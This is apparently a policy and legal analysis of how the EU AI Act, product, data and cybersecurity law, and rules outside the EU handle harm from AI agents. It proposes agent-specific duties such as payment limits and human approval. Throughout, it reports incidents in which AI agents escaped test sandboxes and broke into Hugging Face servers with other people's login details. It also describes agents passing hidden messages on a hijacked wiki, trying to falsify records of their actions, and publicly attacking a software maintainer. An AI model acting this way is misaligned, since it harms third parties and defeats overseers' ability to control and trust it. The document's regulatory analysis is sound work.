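Faroldi (2026), who took part in one of the Code's working groups, accepts in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that the Code identifies the right dangers. But Faroldi argues that its remedies, such as filters and training a model to refuse, are meant for ordinary products. Because an agent's harm comes from its whole course of action, Faroldi considers filtering single inputs and outputs "structurally insufficient". Filters also do little about loss of control if the agent can get around them. More fundamentally, Faroldi objects that the law still requires providers to foresee harms from a model whose possible actions have no clear limit.

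The agent that emailed a summary with customers' private data illustrates the first point, since a filter could have passed every step. But Faroldi's account of the Code is too narrow. The Code requires tests with scaffolds and monitoring after release, and its examples of safeguards include ways to make a model's reasoning visible and to stop the model from undermining other safeguards. Conventional measures can also help with agents. OpenAI found that its ordinary instructions and scaffold made attacks on infrastructure much rarer. Faroldi's point about foresight is more convincing, because better tests reduce surprises but don't eliminate them.

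Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act but give the main reason for putting duties on model providers, which is that some faults are easier to fix once, in the model, than in every agent built on it. Their examples are repeating sensitive training data and generating prohibited content. A tendency to get around obstacles seems to be another such fault, since training helped produce it and every builder who uses the model inherits it.

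How much this helps depends on whether the model provider is better than builders at making the fix. Suppose 1,000 builders must each add the same safeguard, and each has a 90% chance of getting it right. On average, about 100 agents will stay unprotected. If the model provider makes the fix instead, also with a 90% chance of success, the average is the same, but either all the agents are protected or none are. If the provider's chance of success is 99%, the average falls to 10. Model providers usually have more expertise and money than builders, so the higher figure is plausible for faults in the model itself.

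However, only the builder or the shop can set a refund limit. The model provider does not know that one shop wants to stop at €100 and another at €500, and training cannot supply that information.

The model rules therefore close part of the gap, chiefly for severe harms that come from what advanced models can do and tend to do. They do much less about the permissions that turn an ordinary mistake into a serious one. The Act leaves those to its rules for systems. If the provider of an office agent has properly excluded every high-risk use, the agent can have access to a company's email, files and bank account, and the Act requires no one to limit what it does with them.

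## Harm before release, incident reports and enforcement

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model or system on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack happened during an internal test. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the Act applies to such a case and whether OpenAI had to report it.

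### Why the Act starts at the market

European product law usually starts to apply when a company first supplies a product in the EU. A toy maker, for example, can build prototypes in its workshop without telling an inspector, because no child can buy them. The AI Act follows this pattern. Under Article 3, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. The Act also applies once somebody puts a system into service, which includes a company's first use of its own system for its intended purpose.

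Article 2 of the Act excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research. It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service (quoted in an analysis by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models). The preamble (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) justifies these exclusions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. This reasoning holds for products that stay where their makers test them, such as toys, but some agents have got onto the internet during testing.

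The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying a hiring tool on actual applicants. Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* sets out the rules for such trials of high-risk systems. Organisers normally need an approved plan and the participants' consent.

The Act uses the phrase "real-world testing" for planned trials outside the laboratory. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a test and broke into real servers, which could arguably count, but OpenAI had tried to keep them in a sandbox and Hugging Face never agreed to take part. MLex (2026), a legal news service, says it is unclear how the rule applies to a model that escapes from a test.

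### Can the Act apply to an agent that escapes?

Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that, according to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The EU's AI Act partly supports this, because a provider must notify the Commission soon after a model passes the computing threshold, which can be months before release.

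The argument works well for a model that later goes on sale, since the AI Office can then ask how the company handled the risks during training. It is weaker for a model that is never put on the market, because the company may never legally become its provider.

The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research sets out a fuller version, in which the Act could apply as soon as a company releases a system to its own staff, or once people in the EU use the system's output. This seems reasonable for an agent that does real work inside a company, like the OpenAI model that had to post results to Slack. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because those agents were being tested and nobody was relying on their work.

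A third argument is based on effects in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told the broadcaster Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

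Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The wording supports his view, because placing a product on the market normally involves somebody supplying it, and nobody supplies an agent that breaks out. But the effects argument leads to the most sensible result, because a company whose servers an agent has broken into suffers the same harm whether or not the agent's model was released.

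Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident separately does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exclusion covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejects that reading and says the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around experimental agents.

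The Commission may be able to leave the hardest question, the status of unreleased models, undecided by limiting its case to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The exclusion covers testing before release, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for those agents if Sol was already on the EU market in July.

### What counts as a serious incident

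The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) discusses in its account of the Commission's draft guidance:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
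- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

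Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that providers of these systems report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
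| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 2 in urgent cases |
| Refund agent | Only if its base model has systemic risk | No |
| Recruitment agent | Only if its base model has systemic risk | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

The table shows a gap in reporting duties for ordinary agents. If an office agent that is not high-risk causes serious harm, the AI Act does not require its provider to report it. The provider of the base model may have to report it, but must first find out what happened inside another company's product.

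Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that it did, but that future incidents may escape the duty. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the test took place before release and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters notes that the most demanding tests of a model happen before it goes on sale, so the rules would not cover some of the riskiest moments. Aviation solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

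OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, so a reporting channel existed in practice, but this doesn't show whether the company was required to use it.

### Warnings that come before the harm

An escalating agent may take many steps before it does serious harm, and a warning would be most useful during those early steps. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but a company has little reason to report at that stage if incidents are defined by harm.

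In another OpenAI case, agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly to pass messages to each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable harm. The Code sets a five-day reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches and a fifteen-day deadline for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for unintended behavior that hurts no one. OpenAI filed a report anyway. Outside researchers had found the posts, so a duty to report would have been useless until OpenAI noticed them.

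American state laws have a similar weakness. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of their four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face attack met every part of this test. METR later found that some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, which makes the deception easier to prove, but not the higher risk of catastrophe.

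Agents constantly do odd things, and an office that received every odd log would struggle to find the important ones. This is a good reason to limit reports made before any harm to a short list of warning signs, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, but it doesn't justify requiring reports only after harm.

### Harm in small pieces

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how well reporting criteria catch real incidents. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI law and on rules from health, finance and aviation, and applied them by hand to ten incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, when, and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

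Under the researchers' criteria, five incidents called for international coordination, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked best when harm was severe, started at a clear moment and had an identifiable link to AI. They worked less well for harm that built up slowly. During one episode, users of the image generator Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might count as moderately severe, but the whole episode was much worse, and it met the criteria only because they allowed related incidents to count together.

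One of the two alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its proposed change. Nobody has identified who ran the agent or which model it used. Even a perfect definition of a serious incident would not have led to a report from the provider, because nobody could find the provider.

Gomez and colleagues trace such problems to four features of current rules:

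- They mostly require harm to have happened already.
- They assess each incident separately.
- They use legal thresholds that a developer cannot easily measure, such as a breach of rules on fundamental rights.
- They assume that harm comes from distinct events, although some harm is continuous.

The study compared the design of its own criteria with the AI Act but tested only the criteria, using ten hand-picked cases, so it cannot show how many incidents the Act would miss. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently. The comparison with finance is still useful. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause, and one of its thresholds for a major incident is a loss of more than €100,000.

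Under a similar rule, if a flaw in a model cost 1,000 shops €90,000 each, the model's provider would have to report the combined loss, even though each loss is below the threshold. The AI Act mentions risks that spread at scale but has no such rule for adding up incidents.

Suppose 1,000 employers each build a recruitment agent on the same model, and a flaw makes every agent reject two qualified applicants because of a disability. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats breaches of fundamental rights as reportable only if they are serious and happen on a large scale. An employer that knows of only two rejections may decide that it doesn't have to report them. Nobody will see that there were 2,000 in total unless the employers share what they know.

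### Harm from several agents

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the same draft assumes each incident involves one system and one event. In one of their examples, the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised prices by reacting to each other. No single algorithm failed, so it is hard to say which provider had an incident to report.

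They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. They argue that the draft would not clearly make this attack reportable, because the harm came from the combined effect of many tasks. This slightly overstates the problem. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the draft accepts an indirect link between a system and the harm, as when a doctor acts on an AI system's wrong analysis and the patient suffers. By the same principle, serious harm that results from a long chain of small steps should also count.

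The objection is stronger when agents from different companies take the steps. If two network agents escalate their responses to each other until a hospital's systems fail, both providers might have to report the incident because their agents indirectly caused it, assuming that both agents are high-risk systems. Each provider would report only its half of the exchange, perhaps to authorities in different countries. If the hospital is working again by morning, the providers could also argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

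Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These tools could help the office connect two parts of the same incident, but only if someone outside the companies notices that they are related.

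### Enforcement from August to December 2026

On 31 July, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the AI Office's main powers, which are to demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

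The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that in serious cases the Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The Office has said it prefers to start with informal technical talks and use its formal powers if those fail.

On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to MLex, they went to more than 30 companies worldwide. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

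In September, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident, in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares describes the failure to report as a breach of the AI Act. The Commission evidently thinks that companies must report at least some incidents from testing, however critics interpret the exclusion. It also confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when, which matters because companies must report without undue delay.

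In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

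Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, a court may eventually have to decide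 what the testing exclusion covers.

### What the AI Office can realistically do

The AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Scannell understated these formal powers in telling MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can only impose fines. But a withdrawal achieves nothing if the company never offered the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. OpenAI has in fact stopped using its research model. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require safeguards, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

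The Office also has few staff. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. The same month, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported slightly different figures from a Commission official, who said the whole Office had 145 people, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

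A unit of 36 people with more than 30 companies to question has about one person for each. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack alone took three people six days. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI therefore wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would be a sensible use of its staff, but it would leave little time for smaller models that run agents in sensitive places.

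National authorities supervise most other agents. If a recruitment agent discriminates because of a fault in its base model, a national authority may receive the report on the agent while the AI Office holds the technical file on the model. The two authorities would have to work together to find the cause. When one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office normally supervises both, which removes this problem but gives the Office more work.

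### Other laws that may apply

Other EU laws also apply to harm from agents, and some of them do not depend on whether a product is on the market.

**Product liability.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective agent can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a company's financial losses, so neither the kitchenware shop that paid wrong refunds nor Hugging Face could use it. They would have to rely on a contract or on national law, under which they would usually have to prove fault.

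A manufacturer can also argue in its defense that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. In the interview with Soares, Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want something to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Accepting the company's statement as enough would reward ignorance, because the less a company understood its agent, the more easily it could claim that it hadn't wanted the agent to escape.

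**Data protection.** The GDPR has no general exclusion for products under test, so it can apply to an unreleased agent that reads somebody's personal information, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did, if the case is sufficiently connected to the EU. Organisations must normally report a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a recruitment agent emails applicants' medical details to the whole staff, the employer may have to tell the data-protection authority, and the agent's provider may also have to report under the AI Act. A&O Shearman notes that the Act has provisions to limit double reporting. The GDPR does not cover a wrong payment or a crashed server that involves no personal data. Most of its duties fall on the organisation that uses the agent.

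**Cybersecurity.** The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators of important services, such as hospitals and energy companies, to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. This helps authorities learn of an attack by an agent, but the victim has to make the report and may not know that an agent was responsible. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, among other duties, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Like the AI Act, however, it applies to products on the market. It also does little about an agent that causes damage with permissions its owner gave it, because the agent does not need to exploit a security flaw.

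EU law also requires member states to punish hacking, but only when somebody does it intentionally. An agent cannot be a defendant, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have a strong case against a person who did what those agents did, but they may have nobody to charge when the escalation was unintended.

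## Proposals for duties written for agents

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on what a system is for or how capable its base model is. A duty written for agents would depend on the actions the agent can take, such as paying money, deleting data or writing to strangers. Researchers, professional bodies and governments have suggested several such duties. The table applies them to the kitchenware shop's refund agent.

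| Duty | What it could require | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and permissions | The refund tool rejects large amounts, and the agent cannot change its own limit | A mistake becomes a costly action, or the agent turns to stronger tools when weaker ones fail |
| Approval before irreversible acts | A manager confirms a large refund before the money leaves | The agent acts too fast for anyone to correct it |
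| Records of whole action chains | The scaffold logs every tool call and result where the agent cannot alter them | Harmless-looking steps add up to harm |
| Identification of agents | Messages and payment requests carry a code that leads to the shop | Agents with different owners provoke each other |
| Reporting of cumulative incidents | The builder adds up similar wrong refunds at all its customers and reports the total | One flaw causes small losses in many places |
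| A named responsible party | One company answers for the model, scaffold and tools together | Each company sees only part of the system |

Limits on tools probably take the least effort of these, because they work without anyone present. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to build limits into the software instead of relying on prompts. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use and the most it can pay out. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those terms. Someone still has to choose the right limit, though, since a refund agent with a €100 limit per payment can repeatedly pay out €99 in error.

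A duty to keep logs would help investigators, but interpreting the logs would still take time and skill. Nugteren cites a study in which AI systems read logs of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The best method identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the step at fault in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

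IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Nugteren wants other companies' systems to be able to read such identifiers, perhaps along with a certificate listing the agent's tools. In the example of the two network agents, the second company could then phone the first instead of probing its servers. But identifiers mainly help with agents that use their own credentials, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login details.

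Deciding who should be responsible for the combined system is harder. IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable and advises it to settle other companies' obligations by contract, but a kitchenware shop can hardly negotiate such a contract with a large model company. Nugteren would divide the work by what each company can see. Model providers would disclose how their models behave with other agents and where they have not tested this, while builders and deployers would test the agent in its actual setting. A law could make the builder responsible by default and shift responsibility to the shop if the shop loosens the builder's limits. The builder is also well placed to add up incidents, because it can see complaints from all its customers.

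### Approval before an irreversible refund

Suppose the law required a person to approve any irreversible action, and a shop uses an agent to pay 1,000 refunds a week. Of these, 950 average €35, and the other 50 are above €100 and average €240. The agent gets 2% of each group wrong. These figures are illustrative.

The duty, read literally, would cover every refund to a bank card, because the shop cannot simply take the money back. An employee who spent two minutes checking each request would need about 33 hours a week, which would cost €800 at €24 an hour. Wrong refunds total €905 a week, so catching four out of five would save €724. The shop would lose money on the checks and have little reason to keep the agent.

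If she checks only the refunds above €100, the work takes 100 minutes and costs €40, and saves €192 on average. A workable duty therefore needs a threshold. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything above a limit the user has set. For the refund agent, this could mean a pause whenever:

- refunds on one order add up to more than €100
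- the day's refunds add up to more than €10,000
- the agent tries to change a limit, a password or a customer's bank details
- one message would go to more than 20 customers

Counting refunds by order stops the agent from splitting a €140 refund into two payments of €70. The daily total limits the damage from many small mistakes. The agent that misread the new returns policy would reach the total in about 13 minutes, so the shop would lose at most €10,000 instead of €90,000.

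The approver should be someone who is authorized to make the refund and understands the returns policy. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it tends to make the same mistakes. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, the agent that reset its email setup asked for confirmation from someone who was not its owner. The approval must also reach the payment tool by a route the agent cannot use. Otherwise, an agent that finds a manager's password could approve its own request.

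IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear. The agent might ask the manager to approve a €180 refund to a bank card, and tell her that the parcel arrived 40 days ago and that the exception for damaged goods may apply. She can approve the refund, refuse it or change the amount. If she does not answer, the scaffold should hold the payment. A customer who complains on Saturday may then wait until Monday, which is another drawback of the duty.

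The duty can fail if the manager stops reading the requests, which may happen after a few months because about 49 of the 50 she gets each week should be approved. If she reads one in four properly and approves the rest at a glance, the average saving falls from €192 a week to €48. Every payment is still recorded as approved by a person, so the owner trusts a safeguard that has mostly stopped working, and the manager may get the blame for a bad refund.

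To detect such habits, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse or change requests and how quickly they respond. At a small shop, the refusal rate takes weeks to become informative. Even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to refuse in 36% of weeks, because all 50 large refunds would be correct. Three weeks without a refusal would be more suspicious, since a perfect reviewer would have only a 5% chance of going that long without one. The shop could find out sooner by including a few test requests that it knows to be wrong.

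Companies already limit approval requests in different ways. According to IMDA, Dayos divides support tickets into three groups. Its agent handles the 60% that are low-risk and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. An engineer must approve the agent's work on another 30%. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, asks for approval to edit files in each new session, but a user's approval of a command can last for a whole project unless a later use looks suspicious. Longer-lasting approvals reduce interruptions, but one careless approval can cover many later actions.

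Approval is much less effective against harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. A manager who sees only a request to send a summary of customer feedback has no reason to refuse. The request would also have to show which private records the agent had read and who would receive the summary.

### Legal routes in the EU

Technical standards could add detail to duties already in the AI Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati, of The Future Society, want the standards to explain how people can oversee autonomous agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Most are unfinished. The standards will help with recruitment agents but not with refund agents, which are not high-risk.

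For providers of models with systemic risk, Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for guidance from the AI Office. They want it to explain:

- which uses of a model in agents a provider must foresee
- what adequate protection against loss of control looks like
- who must deal with risks that arise only when agents interact

Issuing guidance on existing duties is probably the fastest route, because the duties already apply and guidance needs no vote in Parliament. The Commission has already begun to address agents in drafts. Nugteren reports that its May 2026 draft on transparency covers agents whose provider cannot tell whether they will interact with a person. Under the draft, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to interact with one.

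The Commission could also use its power to extend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Nugteren reports that The Future Society sees a case for updating the list because of the risks agents create. Yousefi and colleagues, whom Nugteren also cites, propose a "Risk Jump", which would make any sufficiently autonomous system high-risk, whatever its field. Nugteren finds the principle worth considering but would also look at whether the agent acts on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. For example, an agent that can move money is very different from one that only queries a search engine.

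Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas already on it. A Risk Jump that covered every field would therefore probably need a vote by Parliament and the member states. It would also impose all the high-risk requirements on a refund agent that may need only a payment limit and an approval step.

New legislation could apply to any agent. The European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, has asked lawmakers to amend and add to the AI Act (*Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). It wants oversight to continue while an agent is running. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not create a category for agents.

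Another possibility is consumer law. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, written by the law professor Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, looks to the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Busch wants the EU to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, and to build consent and redress into the technical protocols that shopping agents use. In July, CERRE expected a proposal for the act in the third quarter of 2026, but the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

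### Rules outside the EU

Several governments outside the EU have written rules or advice that could apply to agents.

| Measure | Names agents? | Binding? | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026) | Yes | No | Limit agents, keep people accountable, test and monitor, inform users |
| US federal practices for AI incidents (2026) | Yes | No | Restrict access, monitor agents, be able to stop them, report incidents |
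| California's frontier AI law (2025) | No | Yes | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | No | Yes, due to apply from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting |
| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | No | Yes | Take responsibility for content and, for some services, assess security |

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the world's first framework to offer a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Few laws could be revised that quickly, but the framework is voluntary, so careless companies can ignore it.

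In October, after an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal, members of Singapore's parliament asked about Singapore's defences. The government answered that existing guidelines and regulations cover agents, but that it was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, it released a starter kit for testing which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). In November, the government was still working on further safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

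The US federal government has mostly worked on voluntary standards. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative to develop standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes a related NIST project on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Booth (2026) continued this work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

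*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the federal document closest to the problem of unintended escalation. It calls AI "super intelligence" and sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. The practices include giving agents only the access they need, limiting communication between them, and assuming that they will often find and exploit security flaws.

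The agencies define a "control incident" as significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass an operator's limits. Such an incident need not affect anyone outside the company, and the document also covers near-misses. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May would probably have qualified weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so this definition is better suited to early warnings than one based on harm. However, it excludes cases that attackers cause through prompt injection, and the agencies have not yet developed a common scale of severity.

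After a meeting of more than 400 people in May, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as one of the issues that need more work.

The California and New York laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they place no duties on a shop or a company that merely builds an agent. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. It normally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. In both states, most types of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm, so the laws are less useful than the federal practices for catching problems with an agent early.

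China's 2023 measures predate the wide use of agents. They make companies that offer services to the public responsible for the content their systems generate, and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. They do not apply to an agent that a company uses only internally. Like the American state laws, they bind companies but do not set rules for chains of actions. No measure in the table both names agents and binds the companies that use them.

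### Objections to a law for agents

A law for agents needs to define what it covers, but *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition and that advances in models make fixed ones obsolete. Some definitions could also undermine the law. ACM defines agentic AI partly by its "minimal or no human oversight". If a law used those words and required a manager to approve every payment, the refund agent might no longer count as an agent once the shop complied, and the duty would lapse.

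Lawmakers could attach duties to actions rather than to the label "agent". A rule could apply to any AI system with a tool for making irreversible payments, whatever its maker calls it. This is close to Mohanty's approach, which focuses on what agents do instead of what they are. The rule would also cover some simple systems that nobody would call agents, but a duty such as a payment limit would cost their owners very little.

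New duties may also overlap with existing law. Mohanty expects current regulations to deal with many of the risks. A recruitment agent in the EU may already need human oversight under the AI Act and data-protection law, so another approval rule could add paperwork without making hiring decisions fairer. This overlap is a good reason to exempt agents that already face equivalent rules and to let one log satisfy several laws. The objection is weaker for the refund agent, because the AI Act does not limit the refunds it can pay.

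These duties would burden small companies most. A shop that pays ten refunds a week would still have to set thresholds, train someone and keep records. The agent's builder could do much of this work by designing the limits and the approval screen once for 1,000 shops. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act already reduces some obligations for the smallest companies. CERRE would also apply lighter rules to agents whose users confirm each step. However, exempting companies based only on their size would be a mistake, because a builder with five employees can supply agents to thousands of shops.

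Some critics would rather wait until the technology settles. CERRE replies that the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become dominant, when change was difficult and costly. That is a reasonable argument for setting rules on shopping agents soon, but it does not show that every proposed duty is urgent. A duty on shops would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the four incidents at Anthropic, which happened during developers' own tests.

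Better enforcement of existing rules might achieve more than new ones. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise to supervise agents, and each new duty would give the same officials more to check. This objection to new duties is persuasive for recruitment agents, because the Act will already require oversight and logs from December 2027, and nobody yet knows how well authorities will enforce those requirements.

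More inspectors would not enable an authority to enforce a payment limit that the Act does not contain. Some duties would also need far less supervision than others. An inspector can check in minutes whether a refund tool rejects a payment over the limit, but may need weeks to learn whether a manager reads what she approves.
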